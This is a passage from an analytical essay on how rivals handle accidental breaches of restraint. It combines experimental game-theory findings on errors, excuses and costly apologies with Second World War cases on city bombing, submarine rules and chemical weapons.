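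The assumption that breaches are independent is easier to get wrong. One faulty valve or badly drafted order can produce three breaches in a week, so a count meant to separate accidents from cheating should treat breaches with the same cause as one. The honest party then has to show that the three had the same cause.

### How people respond to errors

The calculations assume that players follow a rule exactly. To see what people do, Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer for small sums. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not their partner's, so they could show contrition after an accidental defection but couldn't be sure whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A player who cooperated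 gave up some points, and the partner gained between 1.5 and 4 times as many.

Errors made people much more patient. Where the gains from cooperation were large enough to sustain it, players let a partner's first breach go unpunished 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first breach was a mistake.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies the players were using. When the benefit was four times the cost, only 7% used tit-for-tat, while over 60% used strategies that overlook at least one breach. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even where it could in theory sustain cooperation. Tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy in use, about 29.7 points per game, yet 23% of players always broke the rule and could expect only 21. Players could have earned very slightly more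 by breaching once at the start and then switching to tit-for-two-tats, but the estimated share using that strategy was zero.

Cooperation and leniency depended on the error rate and the payoffs. With the same payoffs, players cooperated in 78% of rounds when there were no errors and 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight. When the benefit was just 1.5 times the cost, players were far less lenient, and always breaking the rule was the most common strategy and earned the most.

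Both players saw the same moves in these sessions, but restraint should be much less likely to survive a false alarm that only one side sees. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* with 206 people at New York University. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. One group saw their partners' moves accurately, and the other two saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. In one of these two groups the signals were public, so both partners saw both signals. In the other they were private, so each player saw only the signal about their partner.

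| | Accurate | Noisy and public | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players cooperated | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Held back after cooperating and seeing a breach | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Players with private signals cooperated as often as those who saw everything accurately, although theory had suggested that they would need extremely complex strategies to cooperate at all. Their most common cooperative strategy was quite simple. It keeps a running score between −2 and +2, adds a point for each good signal, subtracts one for each bad signal, and cooperates unless the score is negative. A partner with a good record can therefore survive a false report, while one with a bad record has to earn back trust. Fixed punishment periods, as in the earlier example of two sides that never get back in step, don't take a partner's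 record into account.

The estimates are imprecise, and the difference in lenient strategies between accurate and private monitoring was not statistically significant. But the direct comparison found a significant difference in the same direction. Players who had cooperated throughout were more likely to overlook a first bad signal when signals were noisy.

Noise that affects both sides alike could even help expose cheats. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed an experiment in which both players' public signals are identical if they make the same move and independent if they don't. If the signals differ, the players must have made different moves, which neither signal alone can show. But people may not notice this, since studies in other settings suggest that they struggle to interpret correlated information.

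### When the offender says it was a mistake

None of these players could explain their moves. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) added messages to the game in an experiment with 312 people in Nottingham, reported in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*. The continuation and error rates were again 7/8 and 1/8. In half the sessions, each player had to send a message with every move, stating which move they had chosen. The partner then saw the message next to the actual move, so a player could break the rule and claim, without penalty, that the computer had reversed their choice.

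Messages helped only where cooperation was already worthwhile. When the benefit of holding back was twice its cost, messages raised the share of players who intended to cooperate in the first round from 47% to 60%. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, the share fell with messages from 39% to 28%, a marginally significant drop.

Most messages were true, but accidents were rare enough that most claims of an accident were still lies. Only 24% of the breaches that came with a cooperative message were real accidents in the high-benefit games, and only 8% were in the low-benefit games. In the low-benefit games, players who always cheated and always claimed to have cooperated earned more than any other type.

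Players still took the messages seriously, but they also considered the partner's record. In the high-benefit games, they forgave a claimed accident 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the previous round, but only 16% of the time if the partner had made the same excuse in that round. The excuse itself also helped. After a clean round, players cooperated only 29% of the time if the partner admitted the breach instead of calling it an accident.

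Arechar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which players saw both the intended and the actual move. Most players then responded only to the intention, and cooperation increased even with payoffs for which messages alone had not increased it. This is a reason to invest in evidence about how a breach occurred, such as orders, logs or access for inspectors, instead of relying on assurances.

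All these experiments involved strangers playing short games for modest sums. The results show that people readily allow for error, but they are weak evidence about governments or companies that one breach could ruin.

### What an apology has to cost

An apology that requires a sacrifice is harder to fake than a message alone. According to *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), apologies can restore cooperation in evolutionary models if they require a sacrifice, if nobody can fake them, or if they require some sacrifice and are somewhat hard to fake.

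Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, modelled parties that agree to cooperate over many rounds and sometimes break the agreement by mistake. Without apologies, the parties tended to take revenge by defecting in the remaining rounds. When offenders could apologise by giving up some of their payoff and victims could forgive, even frequent mistakes no longer destroyed the agreement at a certain "sincerity threshold".

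The threshold exists because a breach gains the offender 2 under the payoffs used here. If apologising means giving up less than that and always earns forgiveness, a cheat can break the rule, apologise and still come out ahead. If it means giving up more than 2, the cheat ends up worse off, but an honest offender will still apologise to avoid a long exchange of retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat works in a similar way, since the offender gives up 3 by accepting a round with 0 instead of 3. The victim can also believe this more easily than an expression of regret, because the victim receives part of what the offender gives up.

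The penalty attached to an apology must be larger if some breaches go undetected. If the victim discovers only half of them, a cheat that apologises only when caught incurs the penalty only half the time, so the penalty must exceed 4. But a large penalty also gives honest parties a reason to hide their accidents. One solution is to reduce the penalty for breaches that the offender reports. Suppose the penalty is 2.5 for a reported breach and 6 for one that the victim discovers. Staying silent then brings an average penalty of 3, so an honest party does better to report its accident, and a cheat ends up worse off than if it had complied, whether or not it confesses.

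Rivals would have to agree in advance on what an offender must give up to apologise, which is difficult when their restraint is tacit. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021), a review of work on such models, notes that apologies are uncommon between parties that have made no commitment to each other, especially when apologising requires a large sacrifice.

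## Did stray bombs on London end the limits on bombing in 1940?

Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939 with public promises to limit bombing, but no treaty. According to the common story, which Lock tells in *The Battle of Britain*, the stray bombs that fell on London on 24 August 1940 ended those limits. In this account, Churchill took them for a deliberate attack on civilians and retaliated against Berlin. This enraged Hitler, who switched the Luftwaffe, the German air force, from attacking RAF airfields to bombing London and other cities. The new campaign, the Blitz, gave the RAF time to recover and keep control of the air over southern England.

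The limits on bombing did end after stray bombs fell on London, but Churchill and the German high command had both been thinking about bombing the other side's capital before those bombs fell.

### The promises of 1939

Between the wars, governments tried to agree on rules for bombing. According to Legro, Britain even considered giving up its naval blockade, its most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air warfare in 1938. When war began, Britain and France promised to bomb only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word", and Hitler's government made a similar promise.

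*The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study of this escalation for the US Air Force, explains that Britain's restraint owed a good deal to weakness. In October 1939 the Cabinet decided not to "take the gloves off" first while its air force was inferior to Germany's. It would not bomb the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany invaded Belgium or killed large numbers of civilians in air attacks on an Allied country. The French feared for their cities and opposed any British raid that might provoke retaliation.

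German fighters inflicted heavy losses on British bombers that flew by day in December 1939, so Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, turned to night attacks. Its crews had no electronic aids for navigating in the dark and could find only large, conspicuous targets. Even if the promise to attack only military objectives in the narrowest sense was sincere, the crews could hardly keep to it.

### Freiburg, Mönchengladbach and Rotterdam

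Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. That day the Luftwaffe bombed the German city of Freiburg, apparently by mistake, and caused civilian casualties. For years German propaganda accused the British of this breach of the limits on bombing, calling it a massacre of children. Sallagar quotes a British military historian who, as late as 1949, still counted Freiburg among the causes of Hitler's assault on Britain.

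On the night of 11 May, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany. Legro calls this the first strategic raid of the war, meaning a raid on the enemy's homeland instead of its forces in the field, and thinks it may have been an accident. The Cabinet was still debating whether to allow such raids, and the historian H. W. Koch suggests that Bomber Command acted on its own authority. The evidence is inconclusive. Ministers showed little irritation when they heard on 15 May about further raids on Mönchengladbach and Aachen the night before, so they had probably approved some limited operation by then.

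On 14 May, German bombers destroyed large parts of Rotterdam. The general besieging the city had asked for dive-bombers to attack the Dutch positions, but Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, and his subordinate Kesselring sent larger aircraft with heavier loads. With a Dutch surrender near, the general tried to call off the raid and fired flares as the bombers approached. The crews of at least half the planes didn't see the flares or didn't heed them. Göring and Kesselring testified after the war that they had not known about the surrender talks, but Sallagar thinks they were probably lying. Early reports put the dead at 30,000, but the actual number was about 980. Germany said the laws of war allowed the attack because the city was defended, but few people in the West believed it.

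The next day the Cabinet authorised attacks on industry in the Ruhr, and almost a hundred bombers took off that night. British official histories treat Rotterdam as the trigger, though Sallagar thinks the Cabinet might have made the same decision without it. The historian Richard Overy argues that the desperate position of the Allied armies, not Rotterdam, led to the decision, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Bombing War*. The dates support Overy, since Germany had met the Cabinet's condition about Belgium on 10 May and its army had broken through the French defences on the Meuse by the 13th.

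### Why Germany did not answer in kind

From 11 May the RAF struck in or near German towns every night that conditions allowed, as Overy writes in OUPblog's *The Battle of Britain and the Blitz*. Germany made no comparable attack on Britain that spring, but its bombers attacked several parts of the country on the night of 18 June. Richards, in *The Rationale behind the Blitz*, counts only four nights in July when none came over. Even then, Hitler kept London off the list of targets.

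Hitler's motives are hard to document. Göring wanted revenge for the British raids. Hitler reportedly thought they were a lapse or unauthorised, but this comes from a German general's recollection, which an American author published in 1960. Hitler did want a settlement with Britain so that he could attack the Soviet Union, and the raids were doing so little damage that he could wait a long time before responding.

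Legro puts more weight on doctrine. German plans gave the Luftwaffe three tasks, in order of priority: destroy the enemy's air force, support the army and navy, and bomb the enemy's homeland. The air ministry required heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing. In May and June the Luftwaffe was busy helping the army defeat France. Williamson Murray argues that the Luftwaffe took strategic bombing more seriously than Legro allows.

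Legro adds that the hope of peace can't explain why Hitler still held back after July, when Britain had clearly decided to fight on. Hitler's surviving directive of 1 August forbade terror attacks except on his own order. Sallagar believes that Hitler held back because he saw such attacks as a final blow against an enemy already close to surrender, and did not want to waste their effect. If so, he was only postponing the bombing of London.

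### The night of 24 August

About a dozen German bombers were looking for oil tanks at Thameshaven and aircraft factories at Rochester, some twenty miles east of London. They overshot and bombed the capital. *Saturday 24 August 1940*, a page on a specialist website about the Battle of Britain, describes burning warehouses in the West India Docks, a serious fire near London Wall, and hits on West Ham and Bethnal Green. It gives a toll of nine dead and 58 injured, while Legro gives four dead.

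The best evidence that the crews made a mistake is that Hitler had forbidden them to bomb London. Of the German sources Sallagar consulted, only one mentioned the incident. He suspected that German historians left it out on purpose because it would undermine the claim that Germany later bombed London in reprisal. Sallagar also reported a wartime rumour that the British caused the error by jamming the radio beams that German crews used to navigate.

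Legro writes that the Luftwaffe sent the crews to the infantry as a punishment. His source is a popular history by Cajus Bekker, the same one Sallagar found. As Sallagar describes it, Bekker reported only that a staff officer remembered a message from Göring, who demanded the names of the guilty crews and threatened to send their commanding officers to the infantry. Bekker gave no documents, so this is weak evidence even for the threat. Punishing the crews could have served as an apology only if the British knew about it.

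That same afternoon, a planned German raid on the naval base at Portsmouth had killed more than a hundred civilians, but Britain did not bomb Berlin in response. Both sides had been bombing ports and industrial towns for months, and the ban on bombing capitals was the last of their original limits still in place. A few stray bombs on London could break that limit even though they killed far fewer people than the Portsmouth raid.

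### From Berlin to the Blitz

On 25 August Churchill called for retaliation, and about a hundred bombers set out for Berlin. Bomber Command would have preferred a closer target, and the raid did little damage. A second raid on 28 August caused a few casualties in central Berlin, and two more followed on the 30th and 31st. Hitler returned to Berlin on 29 August. The war diary of the German high command records that by 30 August he had given permission to attack London.

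On 4 September Hitler told a rally in Berlin that Germany would rub out British cities. Spartacus Educational quotes him as promising to drop up to 400,000 kilograms of bombs in a night if the British dropped two, three or four thousand. Three days later some 300 German bombers and 600 fighters attacked the London docks in the late afternoon, and another 250 bombers came after dark. The two attacks killed about a thousand people. The Blitz had killed 43,000 people by the time it ended in 1941, 28,000 of them in London.

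These attacks grew larger, unlike the moves in tit-for-tat. A dozen bombers over London led to a hundred over Berlin, and then to about 550 over London in a single day. Sallagar thinks British leaders were wrong to assume that Hitler shared their idea of a proportionate reprisal.

### Was Churchill looking for an excuse?

Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin well before the accident. In a minute of 20 July, he said he wanted the RAF to be able to reply if Germany attacked London, and gave 1 September as a planning date. Legro takes the date as a sign that Churchill's intentions did not entirely depend on what Germany did. But Churchill may have chosen it for practical reasons, since he also noted that it would be better to wait for longer nights and the new Stirling bombers. The minute proves that he had prepared a reply, but not that he meant to bomb Berlin whatever Germany did.

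Legro suspects that Churchill recognised the London bombs as a mistake, partly because a raid by a dozen aircraft that did light damage did not look like a deliberate decision to start bombing capitals. Britain may also have learned from intercepted signals that Hitler had forbidden such attacks, but the only source for this is an uncorroborated interview with R. V. Jones, a wartime intelligence scientist. Sallagar thinks the British must have assumed that the raid was deliberate, since they expected an invasion and thought it logical for Germany to bomb London first. Anyone who already expected an attack on London could easily have taken even a small raid for the start of one.

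The RAF's beliefs made retaliation more attractive. Hugh Trenchard, who led the service after the First World War, believed that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one, and he kept only officers who agreed with him. From the start of the German offensive in May 1940, air force leaders pressed the government to attack Germany itself. Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing on 7 May because Britain was weaker in the air. By 8 July he saw no way to win without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers. Legro attributes much of this change to the RAF's advice and to the lack of other ways to hit Germany, though he admits that the evidence doesn't settle Churchill's motives.

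In his memoirs, Churchill gave a simpler reason for the raid on Berlin. He wrote that the War Cabinet was in the mood to hit back, and that he believed nothing disturbed Hitler so much as British anger and determination. He was writing years later about his own decision, but his account fits with how quickly the raid followed. It also suggests that he wanted to retaliate whether or not the Germans had meant to hit London.

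Another theory is that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London, and so draw the Luftwaffe away from the RAF's airfields. The political scientist George Quester proposed this in 1966, and the Luftwaffe did eventually shift its attacks to London. But Legro found little direct evidence for the theory, and Sallagar points out that the timing is wrong. The Luftwaffe began concentrating on fighter bases only on 24 August. That day it put the forward airfield at Manston out of action, but the more important bases at Hornchurch and North Weald kept working. The RAF's fighter force was in much more danger two weeks later, but its situation was not yet desperate when Churchill ordered the first raid on Berlin.

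Churchill already wanted to bomb Germany before the stray bombs hit London, and the RAF had been doing so since May. But no document shows that he would have bombed Berlin that week if London had not been hit. The accident probably determined when he bombed Berlin. He showed no interest in finding out whether the bombing of London had been accidental.

### Did the raids on Berlin change Hitler's mind?

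The argument that they did relies mainly on dates. Hitler kept London off limits during three months of British raids on German towns other than Berlin, then lifted the ban within five days of the first raid on Berlin. *Airpower in 20th Century* describes his decision as a response to that raid and adds that the Luftwaffe at first still gave priority to targets essential to the war. Telford Taylor, an American historian whom Sallagar quotes, thought that without the raids the Luftwaffe might have turned to London later than it did.

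German planning documents show that the idea was much older. On 30 June General Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, proposed occasional terror attacks on British cities, which Germany would present as reprisals. No British bomb had yet fallen on Berlin. A draft order of 13 August recommended a ruthless air attack on London, if possible the day before the invasion, so that fleeing crowds would block the roads.

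Overy argues that the September raids were part of the preparations for the landing the Germans had planned for 15 September. People in western Germany had spent weeks in air-raid shelters and were demanding reprisals. The leadership had already ordered the attacks on London, so it could easily satisfy this demand by calling the first big raid vengeance.

Sallagar also doubts that revenge was the main reason, but he thinks Hitler never seriously meant to land against strong resistance. In his view, after the Luftwaffe failed to defeat the RAF in August, Hitler needed a way to drop the invasion without losing face, and destroying London would be spectacular enough to distract the world. Sallagar's best evidence is a note in which Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, recorded Hitler agreeing that he should cancel the invasion only at a moment of great success in the air. But Raeder wrote this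 on 14 September, two weeks after the decision to bomb London, so Hitler may have thought of this use for the raids later. No record survives of Hitler discussing the decision before he made it.

Göring had his own reasons for attacking London. The RAF Museum quotes him telling his commanders on 3 September that the RAF had fewer than a hundred fighters left and that London must be the next target. In fact, British fighters had flown more than a thousand sorties on 30 August. His underestimate of the RAF's strength would have made London a tempting target even if Britain had not bombed Berlin.

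The accident's effect on the timing depends on which plan Hitler would otherwise have followed. If Overy is right that the raids were already part of the invasion timetable, the accident may not have changed the timing. If Hitler would have waited until the day before the landing, as the August draft recommended, the accident brought the attack forward by one to two weeks, because by 30 August he had moved the tentative landing date to 21 September. Even a week could have mattered to the RAF, whose fighter bases near London were taking heavy damage when the Luftwaffe turned away from them, but it would have made much less difference to the limit on bombing capitals.

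### What would have kept the capitals off limits

For the limits to survive, Britain would first have had to treat the bombs of 24 August as Hitler had treated the raid on Mönchengladbach. A prompt explanation from Berlin might have helped, but the British had already rejected Germany's explanation for Rotterdam, and a bare denial would have been no more convincing. Hitler could have made an explanation more credible by publicly punishing the crews or suspending raids near the Thames. Either step would have weakened the threat of invasion, which he hoped would frighten Britain into a settlement.

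The rule would also have needed a wide margin around each capital. Basil Collier, a British official historian whom Sallagar quotes, compared a night bomber crew aiming at a precise target in a defended city to a blind darts player. The Luftwaffe would have had to stop night attacks on the oil tanks and factories along the Thames to avoid hitting London again, and Britain would have had to keep its bombers well away from Berlin.

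Even then, the limit would have lasted only if Hitler wanted it to. He had reserved the right to lift it, and his staff saw a use for bombing London whether or not he invaded. That use would have disappeared only if Britain had surrendered or settled, or if Germany had decided to leave Britain alone and turn east.

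## Why did limits on submarines fail while limits on gas held?

In the First World War, Germany deliberately abandoned a limit on submarine attacks less than a year after an accident had made it stricter. On 24 March 1916 a German submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, a French passenger steamer, in the English Channel, killing at least 50 people. The submarine's captain had mistaken the steamer for a minelayer. Americans were among the injured, and Germany at first told the United States that the submarine had hit another ship. President Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. On 4 May Germany promised that its submarines would not sink any merchant ship without giving warning and saving the people aboard, unless the ship resisted or tried to escape. Its previous promise, made after a sinking in 1915, had covered only passenger liners.

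The accident led Germany to make a stronger promise because the United States was neutral and could punish Germany by joining the war. Germany also attached what would now be called a release clause, which lets a party relax its restraint if a rival does not observe a comparable one. It reserved its freedom of action in case Washington failed to make Britain follow the laws of war at sea. Wilson rejected the condition, but Germany largely kept its promise for about nine months. In January 1917 the German naval staff argued that unrestricted sinkings could force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could make much difference. Germany's leaders began the campaign on 1 February knowing that it risked war with the United States, which declared war on 6 April.

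### The London Protocol and the *Athenia*

Between the wars, the naval powers turned the rule into a treaty. They approved a version at Washington in 1922, adopted it at London in 1930 and reaffirmed it in the London Protocol of 1936. Germany also joined the Protocol, as the Nuremberg judges noted in their verdict on Dönitz (reproduced on the history website PHDN).

Under the Protocol, a submarine was not allowed to sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was calm and land or another ship was near. A submarine had no room for a liner's passengers, and surfacing to give a warning exposed it to guns and aircraft. According to PHDN, the judges read the rule to mean that a captain who could not rescue the people aboard had to let the ship go.

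The 1930 treaty provided no punishment for captains who broke it. In a speech published by Harvard Law School, a defence lawyer at Nuremberg pointed out that the treaty had dropped a 1922 proposal to prosecute violations as crimes. Each side therefore had to rely on the other's fear of losing the arrangement.

When Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, eighteen of Germany's 26 ocean-going U-boats were already on station around the British Isles. Their captains had received orders in August to follow the submarine rules, and Dönitz reminded them by radio that day. Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States, and he remembered what unrestricted attacks had led to in 1917. That evening, about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, Captain Lemp of the U-30 fired two torpedoes at the British liner *Athenia*. Her crew knew the war had started but thought the Protocol protected them.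 Lifeboats carried 1,088 people away from the ship, and 112 died.

Lemp said he took the ship for an armed cruiser because she was zigzagging without lights. Legro writes that her lights were on and she was not zigzagging. The evening was clear, and the U-boat came within 800 yards, close enough for its crew to see that she had lifeboats and no guns. Even so, Legro doubts that Lemp knowingly attacked a passenger liner. He blames the U-boat service, which trained its captains to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and explained the procedure for obeying the rules only on the eve of war. Dönitz, who had trained these men, was the only German leader who suspected at once that one of them was responsible.

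Germany sincerely denied the sinking at first but later lied about it. According to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*, Raeder told the Nuremberg court that once the U-30 had returned, Hitler ordered the navy and the Foreign Office to keep denying the sinking. Two months after the sinking, German propaganda accused Churchill of sinking the ship himself to turn Americans against Germany. Raeder said he had known nothing of that campaign. Dönitz had the U-30's log altered to hide the attack, and Lemp received only a minimal rebuke.

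Admitting the mistake would have embarrassed Germany in the United States, but it was the only way to show that the sinking had been against orders. A court martial would have been an apology that hurt the side making it, which can restore cooperation in the models described earlier. Dönitz also destroyed evidence that an outsider could have used to check Lemp's story when he forged the log.

### From one sinking to unrestricted attack

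Britain took the sinking for deliberate policy and adopted defensive measures. Legro says some of these violated the spirit of the Protocol, if not its letter. British merchant ships reported the position of any submarine they sighted, which made them part of the navy's intelligence network. On 1 October the Admiralty announced that it had told merchant ships to ram U-boats if they could. In a passage that PHDN reproduces, the Nuremberg judges declined to hold Dönitz guilty for his submarine warfare against armed British merchant ships, but they objected to Germany sinking neutral ships in zones it had declared closed.

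These measures made obeying the rule more dangerous. A U-boat that surfaced to warn a merchant ship now risked being rammed or shelled while its target radioed for help. German submariners cited this danger in urging their superiors to lift the restrictions, and by October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. In December, Dönitz ordered captains in War Order 154 not to pick up survivors or concern themselves with the lifeboats, whatever the weather or distance from land. He added, "We must be harsh in this war," according to the extract in nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021).

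Germany probably would have dropped the limit even without the *Athenia*, although the escalation looks like a spiral in which each side treated its own step as a reply. Dönitz had built his service around attacks on trade. He thought he needed 300 U-boats for this, but he had 26 and could normally keep only about nine at sea. Germany therefore lost little by restraint in September 1939, but it would lose more with each new boat. Hitler had held back mainly in the hope of peace with Britain, and that hope was fading, as Britain rejected his offer on 12 October. The accident damaged British trust and gave the submariners arguments for dropping the limit, so it may have hastened the collapse by weeks or months.

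Britain's submarines followed the rules for longer. On 12 December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the Protocol required, but a German aircraft appeared and forced the submarine to dive. Legro says the *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, which would have made it a legitimate target. The *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had no special instructions about the liner and "considered myself bound by international law". He also noted that at the start of the war his superiors had stressed strict obedience to the law.

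Legro contrasts the *Salmon* with the U-30, but the comparison is a little unfair. Lemp, the U-30's captain, met a liner on the first evening of the war, whereas the *Salmon*'s captain had three months to think about what followed. The Royal Navy's surface ships had also stopped much of Germany's sea trade, so British submarines had fewer merchant ships to sink by mistake. And because Britain depended on imports, it had a strong reason to preserve the limit. It did not start attacking German merchant ships without restriction until the spring of 1940.

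### Accidents with gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of chemical weapons, and Britain and Germany confirmed at the start of the war that they would observe it. The earliest known breach came within days, in September 1939, when mustard gas at the Jasło bridge killed some German soldiers and injured others. The German army decided that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, a finding that General Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, later called "a great relief". The Foreign Ministry wanted to publicise the incident, but General Halder, the army's chief of staff, prevented this, apparently because he feared starting a gas war. Restraint was easy for him because Germany was winning the campaign with conventional weapons.

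Germany showed similar restraint in the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1941 its commanders reported five Soviet gas attacks, one by a bomber, two by artillery and two by armoured vehicles. Twelve soldiers had mustard wounds, but the commanders' superiors found too little objective evidence to confirm the attacks. They conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb and took the matter no further. That July, after capturing a German manual on the offensive use of gas, the Soviet Union accused Germany of preparing for gas warfare. Germany promptly announced through its news agency that the manual was for training, which the Geneva Protocol allowed.

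British officials also tried to avoid acknowledging violations. In late 1940 the War Office heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. The British commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation, but the War Office refused because a threat that Britain might not carry out could reveal its fear of a gas war. If Italy did use gas, Britain would not publicize it. In 1942 the army had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but thought it best to ignore this because India was vulnerable to gas attacks.

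The armies that suffered or investigated these gas violations kept quiet so that nobody would press for retaliation. After the *Athenia* sank, Germany hid its responsibility, which left Britain suspecting that Germany had abandoned the limits on submarine warfare.

The Allies tried to hide an accident with their own gas at Bari in December 1943. The American ship *John Harvey* was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, each weighing 100 pounds, in case Germany started using gas. When German bombers destroyed the ship, mustard spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and a cloud drifted over the town. Legro writes that about 1,000 civilians died, in addition to soldiers, and that the contaminated water and air killed many of the victims. Allied commanders imposed censorship and had medical reports describe the wounds only in general terms. When they realised they could not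 keep the secret, they prepared a statement that the Allies would use gas only if the enemy did so first, but were fully ready to retaliate. They would not deny the accident, which they called "a calculated risk".

Legro contrasts the cover-up at Bari with Britain's response to the stray bombs on London in 1940. But nobody at Bari had broken the ban on first use, and the Allies knew the gas was theirs, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust an enemy's explanation. They also had an ordinary reason to hide a disaster caused by their own secret cargo. The risk was that Germany would take the cargo as evidence that the Allies were about to use gas.

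An incident at Anzio, also in Italy, would be much better evidence, if it happened. A German shell reportedly hit an Allied depot and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him, even though a trick would have put him at a disadvantage. The story rests on the recollection of Lord Ritchie-Calder, who had directed political warfare at the Foreign Office, and it appeared in a book in 1968. Legro dates the incident to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until January 1944. One man's memory of an incident with an uncertain date is weak evidence of how enemies treat explanations.

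Germany remained cautious about gas until the end of the war. In February 1945 the high command ordered its forces to move gas supplies out of the enemy's path instead of destroying them, so as not to give the Allies a pretext for using gas. Moving the supplies was dangerous, and on 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres. The armed forces recommended stopping the transports and telling the Allies where the stocks were. Hitler refused, but the Allies did not respond with gas.

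### Legro's four explanations

Legro compared four explanations of why accidents happen in war and why only some lead to escalation. The first is friction, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion and chance that upset military plans. Friction makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely when operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.

The second explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Escalation is likely when striking first brings a large advantage, or when a side could lose its weapons by waiting. The third, standard organisation theory, assumes that armed forces with similar structures behave alike. They want autonomy, prefer to attack and follow established routines, so they can be expected to escalate with any weapon they have prepared to use.

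Legro attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service trains to use the weapons it favours and works to prevent accidents with those it dislikes. The same preference determines whether it retaliates for an enemy's accident or excuses it. Services with the same structure can hold different beliefs.

The table gives Legro's verdicts. "Yes" means that an explanation predicts an accident or escalation, and the last column shows whether one occurred.

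| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organisation theory | Organisational culture | Occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain sinks its own submarine *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmon* meets the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, submarines | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
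| Britain, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases. Standard organisation theory, which predicts escalation every time, is right in three. Friction and the security dilemma each make a clear prediction in six cases and are right in two of them.

Legro uses each navy's culture to explain the two submarine accidents. The Royal Navy regarded the battleship as decisive and the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. British submariners had a tradition of hunting other submarines, and even their listening equipment was designed for it, while German equipment was designed to find merchant ships. On 10 September 1939 the British submarine *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*. Each navy's first serious mistake was therefore to sink the kind of vessel it had prepared to attack.

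For bombing, the table covers Germany's failure to answer the British raids of May 1940 and Britain's reply to the bombs on London. The Luftwaffe mainly supported the army, while the RAF believed in bombing the enemy's homeland. Friction predicts escalation by both sides, because night navigation was difficult. The security dilemma predicts restraint by both, since no single raid could cripple a country and each side could safely wait to find out what had happened.

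Legro argues that limits on gas held because neither army wanted to use it. British officers had disliked the civilian chemists and special units that came with gas in the First World War. German officers planned fast advances, which heavy gas equipment and contaminated ground would have slowed. The other three explanations all predict escalation, because the accidents happened during intense fighting, both sides had trained to use gas, and a surprise gas attack promised a large advantage.

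Some of these verdicts depend on how Legro reads the explanations he finds weaker. In his text, friction makes escalation equally likely for British and German submarines, but the table lists this as "no" for both the *Bremen* and the German case. His reading of the security dilemma is also open to question for gas. He acknowledges that gas was not a weapon that a side had to use at once or lose. An army that suffered a surprise gas attack could still respond, so it had time to investigate first. Jervis's version of the security dilemma predicts restraint under those conditions.

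### Fear of retaliation

Deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation for gas, since both sides had gas and neither wanted to be attacked with it. Legro's own evidence includes several signs of this fear, such as Halder's ban on publicity and the British army's worry about India. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, and a false alarm could have started a gas war.

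Japan's and Italy's use of gas also suggests that fear of retaliation restrained countries more than dislike of the weapon did. Japan used gas against China, which had little ability to retaliate, but did not start a gas war with Britain or the United States. Italy had used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

Legro replies that British policy did not change when the danger receded. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. When Churchill asked them that summer to consider using gas against Germany, they objected that it would take bomb loads away from explosives and incendiaries, which the RAF trusted. This is good evidence that a service's preferences affected the decision. It doesn't rule out fear of retaliation, because German gas could still have reached British cities and the Allied armies in France.

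Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the limits on gas held, either. Britain and Germany could both bomb cities, and each expected the other to retaliate, but the limits on bombing collapsed within a year. The RAF was willing to accept retaliation because it thought bombing could win the war. No comparable group in either country believed gas would win the war.

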